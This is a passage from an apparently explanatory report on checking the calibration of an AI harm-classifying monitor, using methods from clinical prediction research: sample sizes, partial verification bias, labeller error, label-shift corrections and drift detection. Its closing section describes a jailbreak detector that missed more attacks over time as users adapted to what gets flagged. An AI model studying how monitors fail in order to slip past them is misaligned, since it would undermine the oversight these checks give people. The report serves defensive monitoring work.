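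Pate and colleagues applied this to the tumour types in ADNEX. Telling benign masses from stage II–IV cancer would require 246 patients, but telling stage I cancer from cancer that has spread from another organ would require 13,063. Those two types of cancer are hard to tell apart, and only 8.4% of patients have either. The ADNEX developers had 3,506 patients. A rule of ten cases per coefficient would require 4,967 patients if researchers count the 17 coefficients in one equation, but about 19,900 if they count all 68, as Van Calster and colleagues do. If researchers cannot get enough patients, Pate and colleagues suggest merging categories, using fewer predictors or accepting more overfitting for the pair that is hard to tell apart.

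The monitor's joint recalibration, which has two predictors, needs about 840 conversations, including 42 severe ones, given the 80/15/5 mix and Pate and colleagues' cautious default for $R^2$. The sample has to be this large to separate moderate from severe harm. Pate and colleagues also require estimating each category's overall share to within 5 percentage points, but that margin is useless for a harm that occurs in 0.5% of conversations. The O/E interval is a better target for such a rare harm.

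The formula doesn't cover corrections with penalties, such as structured matrix scaling. Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2026), in *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, use simulation instead. They assume a true model, generate many data sets of one size from it, fit the planned method to each, and count how often the result is good enough. In an example on pre-eclampsia, a penalised regression fitted to 456 patients had a 70% chance of a calibration slope between 0.85 and 1.15. Raising that chance to 90% took about 1,000 patients. Their examples have yes/no outcomes, but a company could simulate its three categories the same way, for both recalibration and validation.

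### Labelling only what the monitor flags

Labelling only the conversations that the monitor flags is the easiest way to collect severe cases, but it leaves out the ones the monitor misses. Clinical researchers call the error this causes partial verification bias. According to the review *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, leaving out unchecked cases makes sensitivity (the share of true cases that the test flags) look too high, and specificity (the share of other cases that it clears) look too low.

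*Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria* (Rwebembera, Spaziani and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which nurses in Uganda screened 11,198 children for rheumatic heart disease. All 522 children who screened positive had a full heart scan, but only 3,301 of the 10,658 eligible children who screened negative had one. The scans found 98 cases among the positives and 24 among the sampled negatives. Each sampled negative represents about 3.2 children, so the nurses probably missed about 77 cases, and simple weighting gives a sensitivity of 56%. The team's correction, which also used each child's age, sex, weight and school grade, gave 60.0% (95% confidence interval 46.6% to 73.5%). Ignoring the sampling would give 98/122, or 80.3%.

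Rare harms make the correction much less certain. Suppose the monitor flags 10,000 of a million conversations, and reviewers label all of these and find 4,000 severe cases. They also label a random 1,000 of the other 990,000 and find one severe case. That case represents an estimated 990 missed cases, so the estimated sensitivity is 4,000/4,990, or 80%. Without weights, the estimate would be 99.98%. But the 95% interval for one case in 1,000 runs from roughly 25 to 5,500 missed cases, or a sensitivity of 42% to 99%. Even if the reviewers had found no severe cases in the sample, the interval would extend to about 3,600 missed cases. If they had labelled 16,000 unflagged conversations and found 16 severe cases, it would narrow to about 570 to 1,600.

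Stratified sampling makes better use of the labels. The company divides the unflagged conversations by score, labels a larger share of those with high scores, and weights each label by the number of conversations it represents. Suppose that 800 of the 990 missed cases are among the 40,000 unflagged conversations with the highest scores. Splitting the 1,000 labels evenly between that group and the other 950,000 would cut the standard error from about 990 cases to 650. A simple random sample would need more than twice as many labels to achieve the same reduction. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 950,000 low-scoring conversations, so stratification helps least with harms to which the monitor gives low scores.

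If the severe-harm probability alone determined which conversations reviewers labelled, the calibration curve for severe harm is right without the weights. Among conversations with a prediction of 10%, for example, the share of severe ones doesn't depend on how many the company chose to label. Sensitivity, O/E, the c statistic and the Brier score need the weights because they combine conversations with different predictions. The calibration curve for moderate harm may need them too, because conversations with the same moderate-harm probability can have different severe-harm probabilities.

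*Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) compares the main corrections: weighting the checked cases, estimating how common the disease is at each test result, and imputing the missing diagnoses. All of them assume that the decision to check a case depended only on recorded information, here the test result. That assumption would fail if reviewers also labelled user-reported conversations and the company kept no record of the reports. The review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* lists 48 imputation and correction methods, including some that drop this assumption and some for three categories.

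If experts label the flagged conversations and a language model labels the rest, their labels could differ on what counts as severe, which would create a different bias. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* notes that the direction of this bias can vary.

### When labels are wrong

Suppose 0.5% of conversations are severe, and labellers recognise 90% of those but also call 1% of the others severe. In 100,000 conversations, they would correctly label 450 of the 500 severe ones and wrongly label 995 others as severe. They would therefore call about 1.45% of conversations severe, and over two thirds of those labels would be wrong. Against these labels, a perfectly calibrated monitor would seem to underestimate the rate of severe harm almost threefold.

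False labels distort estimates most in the sample of unflagged conversations. If one in 1,000 of these conversations is severe, the same labellers would mark about 11 in 1,000 as severe, and ten of those labels would be wrong. The company would then estimate that it had missed 10,800 severe cases, when the true number is 990. Among the flagged conversations, where 40% are severe, fewer than 2% of the severe labels would be wrong. A company with few experts should therefore have them start by rechecking every severe label in the unflagged sample.

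If the company knows the error rates, it can solve for the true rate:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{labelled rate} - \text{false-positive rate}}{\text{sensitivity} - \text{false-positive rate}} = \frac{0.01445-0.01}{0.90-0.01} = 0.005$$

But the corrected rate is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. If the company assumed a false-positive rate of 0.8%, it would get a corrected rate of 0.72% instead of 0.5%, and if it assumed 1.2%, it would get 0.28%. The formula also corrects only the overall rate, not the individual labels required for a calibration curve.

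Labelling mistakes on an ordered scale are often off by one level. *CHOIR* (Rafe and Das, 2026) discusses five-level ratings of injuries in car crashes. Studies that linked police reports to medical records found that the two agreed only about half the time. Most disagreements were between adjacent levels, and agreement was much closer for deaths. Because the errors vary between police agencies, Rafe and Das widen each predicted range of injury levels by an assumed margin of reporting error instead of estimating a single table of error rates. A company that uses several labelling contractors may face the same variation. Errors between adjacent levels also matter more when the lower level is more common. If labellers called 10% of moderate conversations severe, a set with 150 moderate and 50 severe conversations would gain 15 false severe labels.

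### Panels, repeat labels and latent-class models

*Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) notes that most conditions have no single error-free test, and surveys how studies use expert panels instead. In the Ugandan study, at least two members of a panel of seven read each scan without knowing the screening result, and a third settled disagreements. Reviewers of conversations should likewise not see the monitor's probabilities, or their labels may drift towards its predictions and make it look better calibrated than it is.

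Repeat labelling can remove most random mistakes. If three labellers with the error rates above judged each conversation independently and the majority decided, they would catch 97% of severe conversations and call 0.03% of the others severe. About 6% of the severe labels would then be wrong, compared with 69% with one labeller. To limit the extra work, a second and third person can review only the conversations that the first labeller called severe, but this doesn't recover the severe ones that the first labeller missed.

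A latent-class model treats the true category as unknown and estimates it from how the labellers agree and disagree. With three labellers and a yes/no label, there are seven unknowns: the true rate of severe harm, and a sensitivity and false-positive rate for each labeller. The eight possible combinations of labels give seven independent frequencies, which are just enough to estimate the unknowns. Two labellers give only three frequencies for five unknowns, so the model needs further assumptions. In the example, all three labellers would call 365 of 100,000 conversations severe, exactly two would call 151 severe, and exactly one would call 2,939 severe. Fitting the model to all eight frequencies would recover the 0.5% rate and the labellers' error rates without any expert's verdict.

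This works only if the labellers make their mistakes independently. Suppose 200 of the conversations are violent fiction that every labeller mistakes for a real threat. Majority voting and the latent-class model would both count all 200 as severe, and the model's estimate of the rate of severe harm would be about 0.7%. Adding more labellers of the same kind would not correct such mistakes, but clearer guidelines or an expert who knows the context could.

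### What a severity label measures

Even labellers who always agree may not be measuring how bad a harm is. SafeAtlas-VL's levels, for example, reflect how strongly automated judges agree. OpenAI's four-level scale combines how bad a harm could be with how likely it is. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, August 2025) used this scale to compare unsafe responses from models with different safety training.

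| Level | Rough definition |
|---|---|
| Negligible | The worst case is mild, or harm is extremely unlikely |
| Low | The worst case is moderate, but unlikely |
| Moderate | The worst case is moderate, with a real chance of happening |
| High | The worst case is severe, or moderate or severe harm is very likely |

These definitions overlap. A response that could contribute to a catastrophe but is extremely unlikely to do so fits both "negligible" and "high". A reasoning model assigns the level. Its instructions say to consider the harm's likelihood and severity, but they don't include these definitions or any other rule for combining the two. So different graders could reasonably give the same response different levels.

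The mixture also complicates decisions that weight each harm by how bad it would be. If "high" can mean either a severe harm or a moderate one that is very likely, no single weight fits it, and a company that uses the weight for an actual severe harm would ignore how unlikely some of those harms are. Separate labels for severity and likelihood would avoid this. The company could then check the monitor's severity probabilities against the severity labels, and use likelihood when it sets the weights.

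On prompts about biological risk, the grader put 14.7% of the unsafe responses from GPT-5 Thinking in the top two levels, compared with 42.7% for o3, an older OpenAI model. Three to five people also judged each pair of responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, and gave the lowest safety rating to half as many responses from GPT-5 Thinking as from o3. That supports the direction of the grader's comparison, but the raters used a different scale, from "unsafe" to "safe", and saw neither the four levels nor OpenAI's policy. Their ratings therefore cannot show how often the grader assigns the right level.

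### Correcting labels from a model

Model-assigned labels are cheap enough for millions of conversations, and a random sample of human labels can correct estimates based on them. The method is the same as for verification bias, with the grader in the role of the screening test. (Machine-learning researchers call a related approach prediction-powered inference.) Suppose that a grader has the error rates from the earlier example and calls 1,445 of 100,000 conversations severe. Experts check 500 of these and find 156 truly severe. They also check 2,000 of the other 98,555 and find one. The estimated number of severe conversations is

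$$1{,}445 \times \frac{156}{500} + 98{,}555 \times \frac{1}{2{,}000} \approx 500$$

or 0.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.4% to 0.7%. If the experts had checked 2,500 random conversations without the grader's help, they would have found about 12 severe ones, and the interval would have been about 0.25% to 0.84%.

The company can use the same 2,500 expert labels, with their weights, to check the monitor's calibration. It should not rely on the grader's labels alone, particularly if the monitor and the grader come from the same underlying model. Both may then misjudge the same conversations, and the monitor would appear well calibrated because the grader's labels contain the same errors.

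## Correcting for a different mix of cases

A monitor can pass every check on a large, well-labelled sample and still give wrong probabilities on a product whose users have different conversations. If only the shares of harmless, moderate and severe conversations differ, simple arithmetic corrects the probabilities. But other things often differ too, and then the same arithmetic can make the probabilities worse.

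### Why no model is valid everywhere

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues that nobody can validate a model once and for all, because patients and measurements vary between settings and change over time. In one of its examples, researchers used 24 cohorts from 16 countries to test a model that predicts death in hospital from COVID-19. On average, there were 0.65 times as many deaths as the model predicted, but the 95% prediction interval, the range where the ratio for a new cohort would probably fall, ran from 0.23 to 1.89.

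Differences in measurement can be harder to notice. A neural network that detected hip fractures on X-rays had a c statistic of 0.78. This fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing, when researchers matched patients with and without fractures on patient characteristics such as age and pain, and on hospital details such as the scanner model. The network had apparently relied on clues that might not predict fractures at another hospital. A harm classifier could similarly learn that conversations in one customer's format are more often harmful.

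Van Calster and colleagues therefore advise against calling any model "externally valid". They also question whether journals should require an external validation in every paper on a new model, because researchers may report only a setting where the model did well. Regulators and buyers still need some basis for trusting a model, and Van Calster and colleagues recommend testing it locally before use, then monitoring and updating it. A tester can also defend a narrower claim about a defined population whose cases can be sampled. For example, a company could show that its monitor was well calibrated for English conversations on its consumer chatbot in October. That result would not show that the monitor is well calibrated for a bank that uses it in customer service.

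### Causes, effects and case mix

Some changes between settings may be more predictable than others. In *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, van Amsterdam (2025) defines a change in case mix as a change in how common the causes are, while the process that turns causes into effects stays the same. He argues that the effect of such a change depends on whether the features cause the outcome or the outcome causes the features.

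| Causal direction | Clinical example | What the new case mix changes | What should survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features cause the outcome | Predicting a future heart attack from age and cholesterol | How common each set of features is | Calibration |
| The outcome causes the features | Detecting a current heart attack from chest pain | How common the outcome is | Discrimination |
| A third factor causes both | Predicting lung cancer from yellow fingers | How common the third factor is | Neither |

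Calibration depends on how often the outcome occurs among people with given features, so it does not change when only the mix of features changes. If only the outcome becomes more or less common, discrimination stays the same, because it compares the features of people who have the outcome with those of people who don't.

A simulation in the paper illustrates both cases with a screening programme, a general practice and a hospital. In the diagnostic version, 20%, 33% and 50% of patients have the disease, and the disease raises a test result by one standard deviation. The c statistic is therefore 0.76 in all three places. But a model built on the screening data gives a 20% risk to patients whose result is midway between the averages for sick and healthy people, whereas half of such patients in the hospital are sick. In the prognostic version, the patients' features determine their risk, and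 only the spread of risks differs between the three places. A model that gives every patient the right risk stays calibrated, but its c statistic is about 0.70 in screening, 0.65 in general practice and 0.61 in the hospital.

The evidence from real models is thinner. Van Amsterdam re-analysed 1,170 external validations of 342 cardiovascular models. The change in the c statistic varied more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones, as the theory predicts, with a variance about 8.2 times as large (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1). However, only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models, and they covered just 11 models. The interval was also calculated as if all the validations were independent, although many tested the same model. The data contained no measures of calibration, so the half of the theory that concerns calibration remained untested.

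Other studies fit the theory poorly. EuroSCORE predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, so under the theory its calibration should stay stable. In British and Irish data from 2001 to 2011, its average prediction rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Its c statistic stayed between 0.79 and 0.85. Care probably improved, so patients with the same features died less often, and the theory assumes that no such change occurs. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) likewise found that calibration varied substantially when researchers applied prognostic models for liver metastases to other cohorts. The theory can help explain a change after the fact, but a company should not rely on it to predict that calibration will hold.

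### What comes before a harm label

The following application to harm classifiers is an analysis, not a published result. "Harm" can mean a reviewer's judgement under a policy, what the user intended, or damage in the world, and each has a different causal relationship to the text.

Reviewers assign a policy label based on the text, so those who follow the same guidelines should give the same conversation the same label whichever product it comes from. If the monitor's probabilities were right for every conversation, they would stay calibrated on a new product. Its c statistic could still change, because conversations are harder to rank when many are borderline than when most are clearly harmless or clearly severe.

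Van Amsterdam's theorem assumes that the model's probabilities are correct for every combination of features, which is the strong calibration that real models cannot achieve. Suppose the monitor gives a 10% probability of severe harm to both violent role-play and questions about weapons, but reviewers label 2% of the role-play and 18% of the weapons questions severe. If the two are equally common, 10% is correct on average. On a gaming product where 90% of these conversations are role-play, reviewers would label only 3.6% severe, even though they apply the same standard.

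Users have an intent before they write the text. If the share of malicious users doubled but both groups wrote as before, the monitor would still separate malicious users from others equally well, but it would underestimate how common malicious users were. A correction for the outcome mix, here the share of malicious users, suits this case.

Damage comes after the text, but it also depends on facts the text may not reveal, such as whether the user has a laboratory or acts on the advice. If a company moves its monitor from the general public to professional chemists, the same words could carry a different risk. The company then can't safely assume that the monitor's calibration or discrimination will stay the same.

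### The correction for a new outcome mix

Let $\pi_k$ be the share of category $k$ in the validation data and $\pi'_k$ its share in the new setting. By Bayes' rule, $p_k/\pi_k$ is proportional to how often category $k$ produces a conversation like this one. If conversations within each category look the same in both settings, that ratio carries over. Multiplying it by the new share and making the results sum to one gives the new probabilities:

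$$p'_k=\frac{p_k\,\pi'_k/\pi_k}{\sum_j p_j\,\pi'_j/\pi_j}$$

Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, use this formula for any number of categories. Suppose that the monitor's validation set has the usual 80/15/5 per cent mix, that live traffic is 97% harmless, 2.5% moderate and 0.5% severe, and that the monitor gives a conversation probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20:

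1. The ratios of new to old shares are 97/80 = 1.21, 2.5/15 = 0.17 and 0.5/5 = 0.10.
2. Multiplying the probabilities by these ratios gives 0.606, 0.050 and 0.020.
3. Dividing by their sum, 0.676, gives 0.896, 0.074 and 0.030.

The correction can change what the company does. With the costs from the section on decisions, the company would block a conversation with probabilities of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65. After the correction, these become 0.83, 0.02 and 0.15, and the company would send the conversation to a human reviewer instead.

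This is the same adjustment as intercept-only recalibration. Taking log-ratios turns the multiplication into the addition of a constant:

$$\log\frac{p'_k}{p'_1}=\log\frac{p_k}{p_1}+\log\frac{\pi'_k/\pi_k}{\pi'_1/\pi_1}$$

The constants here are −1.98 for moderate harm and −2.50 for severe harm. Ordinary recalibration estimates them from labelled conversations in the new setting, whereas the mix correction calculates them from the outcome shares alone. If the two sets of constants differ by more than chance would explain, something besides the outcome mix has changed.

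The pregnancy study by Van Calster and colleagues allows such a comparison because it reports the outcome shares in all three sets of patients. The next table compares the constants implied by those shares with the intercepts the researchers estimated for their model, M4.

| Comparison | Later patients: implied | Later patients: estimated | Other hospital: implied | Other hospital: estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
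| Failed against womb | −0.14 | 1.19 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Ectopic against womb | 0.34 | 0.60 | 1.18 | 0.86 |

At the other hospital, the shares alone would have given roughly the right correction. (The implied ectopic constants have a standard error of about 0.3 because the development data contained only 12 ectopic pregnancies.) Among later patients at the original hospital, correcting from the shares alone would have moved the odds of a failed pregnancy in the wrong direction, so the method can fail even in a similar setting.

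Other clinical studies give some support to changing only the intercept. *Validation of prediction models* found that baseline risk for patients with heart failure differed substantially between hospitals and periods, while the effects of the predictors hardly varied. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* reports a model that predicts coronary aneurysms in children with Kawasaki disease. The aneurysms occurred in 2.4% of patients in one city and 9.7% in another. The developers attributed the model's miscalibration to that difference and updated only the intercept.

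For AI, the clearest use of the formula is to undo a company's own sampling. Suppose reviewers have already labelled a large random sample, and the company builds its 80/15/5 set by drawing at random from each category. The conversations drawn are still a random sample of their category, so the formula is exactly right. If the company instead finds extra severe cases by labelling more of the conversations with high severe-harm scores, the calibration curve for severe harm stays the same, as the previous section explained. Applying the formula would then wrongly cut a probability of 0.20 to 0.03.

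A difference in shares between two data sets is not enough to tell which of these happened. In a hypothetical sepsis example from *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026), the right remedy was to recalibrate a measurement rather than reweight the patients. Several changes can also occur together. *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models* reweights earlier patients to resemble recent ones, and separately adjusts the average prediction because the event rate had also changed.

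### Estimating the new mix without labels

A company may know the mix of outcomes in its validation set but not in live traffic. Averaging the monitor's predictions on live traffic does not reliably give the live mix, because those predictions still assume the validation mix. Alexandari and colleagues estimate the live mix with an older procedure, expectation-maximisation (EM). EM corrects every prediction using the current estimate of the live mix, averages the corrected predictions to get a better estimate, and repeats both steps until the estimate stops changing.

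Suppose the monitor gives only a high or a low score for severe harm. In the validation data, 5% of conversations are severe, and 80% of those get the high score, as do 5% of the others. The right probabilities in that data are 46% for the high score and 1.1% for the low one. If only 0.5% of live conversations are severe, these probabilities average 3.5% on live traffic, which is seven times too high. The next round of EM lowers the estimated share of severe conversations to 2.7%, and later rounds bring it to 0.5%.

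The procedure needs predictions that are already calibrated. Alexandari and colleagues tested it on image classifiers, including one for eye disease in diabetics, and found that temperature scaling alone often left the average predictions biased. Temperature scaling with an added constant for each category, which is equivalent to fitting new intercepts with one shared slope, worked better. They also recommend using each category's average prediction in the validation data as its old share, instead of its share of the labels. With enough data, EM then returns the original mix if nothing has changed. After these steps, EM generally did better than two other methods based on tables of which categories a classifier confuses.

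When a harm is rare, a small change in how harmless conversations score can cause a large error in its estimated rate. In the example, suppose live users write slightly differently, so that 6% of the conversations that are not severe get the high score instead of 5%. EM would then estimate that 1.8% of conversations are severe, nearly four times the true rate. If only 4% of the non-severe conversations got the high score, it would estimate that none are severe. Unlabelled data can't show whether more conversations are severe or harmless ones merely look more severe.

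Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *RLSbench*, tested what happens when both each category's share and the cases within it change. Their benchmark has 560 pairs of old and new data, including online comments labelled for toxicity. On the language data, an ordinary classifier with its output reweighted to an estimated mix had the best overall accuracy, so the correction can help even when its assumption fails. But they report that the success of the estimates depended on how the cases within categories had changed, and they measured accuracy rather than calibration. They give COVID-19 as an example of the assumption failing, because the share of positive tests changed along with the virus and the ages of infected people. *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that researchers have tested methods for estimating category shares much more on changes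 in the outcome mix than on other kinds of change.

A newer method would probably suit the monitor even less. In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) first count the top categories of the cases the classifier is most confident about. They then go through the rest in order of confidence, correcting each prediction with the counts so far and adding its top category to the counts. They report better estimates than EM on two sets of small images. The method assumes an accurate classifier with high confidence in most cases. It also counts only top categories, so it will miss most severe harm if such harm is so rare that it seldom has the highest probability.

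A random sample of labelled live conversations is a better basis, even if it is fairly small. The interval from 2,500 random labels in the previous section is wide, about 0.25% to 0.84%, but it would still rule out both of the wrong estimates above, 1.8% and zero. The reviewers must apply the same definitions as in the validation set. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* warns that conversations showing signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are so rare that small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers.

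### Validation across many settings

A model's average performance across many settings can hide large differences between them. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016) describes a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg that researchers tested in 12 studies with 10,014 patients. The ratio of expected to observed cases averaged 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.32), close to the ideal of 1, but the 95% prediction interval for a new population was 0.38 to 2.72.

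These figures come from a random-effects meta-analysis, which assumes that each setting has its own true value and estimates how much those values vary. An approximate prediction interval is

$$\hat\mu \pm t\sqrt{\hat\tau^2+\text{SE}(\hat\mu)^2}$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the average over settings, $\hat\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true values, and $t$ depends on the number of settings. For ratios, the calculation uses logarithms. More settings make the average more precise, but they do not reduce $\hat\tau$. In the blood clot example, $\hat\tau$ is about 0.42, so being wrong by a factor of 1.5 is ordinary.

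Discrimination varies too. Riley and colleagues calculated the c statistic of QRISK2, a model of cardiovascular risk, in each of 364 general practices. The average was 0.83, with a confidence interval of only 0.826 to 0.833, but the prediction interval for a new practice was 0.76 to 0.88. The risk in a group labelled "low risk" may also differ in a new setting. Doctors developed the Wells score for hospital outpatients, and 3% of those in its low-risk group had a blood clot, compared with 12% in primary care. Similarly, a company that lets low-scoring conversations through without review could miss more harmful ones than it expects when it takes on a new customer.

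Products, languages and customers are to the monitor what hospitals are to a clinical model. Rates of harm can depend heavily on what people use a system for. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI assistants can disempower their users, found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment varied widely between topics and was minimal in software development, which made up about 40% of use. A coding assistant and a companionship app would therefore have very different mixes of outcomes. According to *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, places that differ considerably in how common an outcome is may also differ in other patient characteristics, so correcting only the share of each outcome may not be enough.

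The company could calculate the ratio of observed to expected severe cases for each product and combine the ratios in a random-effects model. The model would also correct each product's predictions, moving the ratio closer to the average when the product has few cases. Suppose the average ratio is 1 and the products vary as much as the blood clot studies did. If the monitor predicted five severe conversations on one product and reviewers found ten, the raw ratio is 2, but chance could explain much of the excess, so the model would multiply the expected number by about 1.6. If the monitor predicted 100 and reviewers found 200, the factor would be almost 2. To see how well the monitor might do in a new language, the company could fit its recalibration on all languages but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each language.

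Rafe and Das show that pooling can hide low coverage in some groups when outcomes are ordered. For each of 4.04 million Texas car crashes, they predicted a range of injury levels that should include the recorded level 90% of the time. With one threshold for everyone, all seven of their models achieved 90% overall, but each fell to 86.8% or lower for motorcyclists or for drivers without seat belts. One model achieved only 37.4% for drivers without seat belts. Separate thresholds for four groups brought every result to between 89.8% and 90.7%. However, the ranges for the two high-risk groups then covered 3.6 to 4.6 of the five levels on average, which is too wide to give an analyst much information. Separate thresholds also require a lot of data. In an earlier study by the same researchers, with 32 to 355 cases per group, group-specific calibration worsened the trade-off between efficiency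 and fairness.

### Why balanced benchmarks say little about calibration in use

Benchmarks often contain equal numbers of items per category so that a model cannot score well by always giving the same answer. This is reasonable for comparing error rates, but it changes the correct probabilities. Suppose a monitor is perfectly calibrated on a benchmark with equal numbers of harmless, moderate and severe conversations, and it gives one conversation probabilities of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50 for those categories. If live traffic is 97% harmless, 2.5% moderate and 0.5% severe, the corrected probabilities are 0.951, 0.037 and 0.012. A monitor calibrated for live traffic would therefore seem to underestimate severe harm badly on the benchmark.

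The balance also affects which model looks best. *Safety-Flag* uses nearly equal numbers of harmful and benign items. Qwen2.5-32B wrongly flags 18.6% of the benign items and misses 8.7% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B wrongly flags 9.8% and misses 54.1%. With an even split, Qwen makes about 137 errors per 1,000 items and OLMo about 320. If only 5% of items were harmful, Qwen would make 181 errors and OLMo 120, though Qwen would still do better if a missed harm counted ten times as much as a false alarm. Calibration error also depends on the mix. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones, so the overall figure of 0.368 would roughly double in traffic that was 97% benign.

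*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) provides some direct evidence from a moderation model. It tested a cheap commercial classifier on 142,658 online comments, comparing its probabilities with the share of human raters who called each comment toxic. The set included extra comments on which raters disagreed, which made the model look better than it was. The calibration error was 0.25 on the whole set but 0.33 on a random sample of natural comments. Recalibration with a flexible curve lowered the error on natural comments to 0.13.

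A tester can weight benchmark results by how common each category is in use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how often users make such requests. Models refused sexual requests at a similar rate to violent or extremist ones, but the weighted figure was about ten times higher for sexual content because users asked for it far more often.

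The same weighting can estimate calibration in use, but only if the benchmark's items resemble live conversations in the same category. This is doubtful because developers often choose items for being especially clear or tricky. A balanced benchmark also has too few harmless items to rule out frequent false alarms. With 100 items per level, a monitor that gives no harmless item a high severe-harm score could still give one to up to about 3% of harmless conversations in use. That would be up to about 29 false alarms per 1,000 live conversations, when only five of those conversations are actually severe.

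## When users, AI models and harm definitions keep changing

Reweighting old cases to a new outcome mix works only if the conversations within each category stay the same. Several common changes break this condition: users adapt to the monitor, the company replaces the chatbot, the company redefines harm, or the monitor's interventions change the outcomes that reviewers later record. After any of these changes, the company needs new labels. If the monitor's interventions changed the outcomes, the new labels also need to be independent of what the monitor did.

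### Calibration drift in hospitals

Clinical models lose calibration even when nobody tries to manipulate their inputs. Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models using admissions to US Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003 and tested them on admissions from the next nine years. The c statistics stayed at about 0.75, but all the models began to overestimate the risk as the injury rate fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. The overestimation grew over time in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and the neural network. They link such differences between methods to changes in how the predictors related to injury, and a new intercept can't correct for those changes.

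*Validation is not enough* reports that the calibration of several deployed clinical AI systems deteriorated earlier and further than their discrimination. The deterioration was more strongly associated with workflow problems, such as missing or late data, than with changes in the patients. A company that tracks only its monitor's c statistic could therefore notice a problem late. Logging truncated conversations might help it detect problems early.

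Some changes are too sudden for an annual check. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) mentions a hospital that temporarily turned off its sepsis alerts because the first wave of COVID-19 had changed their pattern.

### Updating on a schedule or after an alarm

Scheduled recalibration fits a new correction at fixed intervals, often using only the most recent data (a sliding window). *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* tested this on a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. The developers built the model on data from 2,853 patients from 2007 to 2009, then updated it every quarter from 2010 to 2015 and tested each update on the next quarter's patients. An average quarter had 456 patients and 60 deaths.

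| Strategy | Parameters per update | Brier score, 1-quarter window | Slope, 1-quarter window | Slope, 8-quarter window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.118 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| New intercept | 1 | 0.113 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| New intercept and slope | 2 | 0.113 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Closed testing | 0 to 15 | 0.116 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Refit | 15 | 0.118 | 0.02 | 0.76 |

Refitting on a single quarter meant estimating 15 parameters from about 60 deaths, so the estimates mostly reflected noise. Closed testing did little better on calibration because it sometimes selected refitting. A new intercept gave nearly all of the available improvement in the Brier score, and a longer window made little difference to that score.

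In practice, updates would lag further behind than the study suggests, because nobody knows whether a patient has survived a year until a year has passed. Harm classifiers can be updated with less delay, because reviewers can label a conversation within days.

*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes the trade-off in choosing a window of recent data. A short window follows rapid changes but may contain too few cases, while a long one reacts slowly. The paper's COVID-19 models use a window of the latest 2,000 patients.

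A rough calculation for the monitor shows how the best window depends on the speed of drift. Suppose reviewers label 2,000 random conversations a week and find about ten severe ones. If the company estimates the severe-harm rate from the last $w$ weeks while the true rate grows by a share $d$ each week, the typical error is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{10w}+\left(\frac{dw}{2}\right)^2}$$

The left-hand term is chance, and the right-hand term arises because the average label is $w/2$ weeks old.

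| Window | Error if the rate grows 2% a week | Error if it grows 10% a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 32% | 32% |
| 3 weeks | 18% | 24% |
| 8 weeks | 14% | 42% |
| 16 weeks | 18% | 80% |

Updates can be triggered by drift detection, when the data show a change, instead of following a fixed schedule. Davis and colleagues recommend responding to periods of rapid drift instead of relying only on annual or biannual updates. A common detector, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), adds up the differences between observed and expected cases and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. If the monitor predicts ten severe cases a week and the true average rises to 13, the expected excess in one week is three, which is about the size of ordinary chance variation. After eight weeks the expected excess is 24, compared with chance variation of about nine.

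The company needs to choose the limit carefully because it checks results against it repeatedly. A separate test each week at the 5% level would produce two or three false alarms a year. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, developed a CUSUM whose limits adjust over time, so it can be used alongside regular model updates. They applied it to a model that predicts nausea after surgery, using data from the pandemic.

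The company knows when it will launch a new chatbot, revise its policy or start blocking conversations, so it can plan a validation for each of these changes without waiting for an alarm. The fourth change, users' adaptation, has no set date.

### Users who learn what gets flagged

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, trained a jailbreak detector on one month of data from 2023 and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Retraining it every week on its own predictions prevented most of this increase, but they warn that this method fails against entirely new attacks. They also assume that attackers don't know about the detector. Users who can see which messages a monitor blocks might adapt faster.

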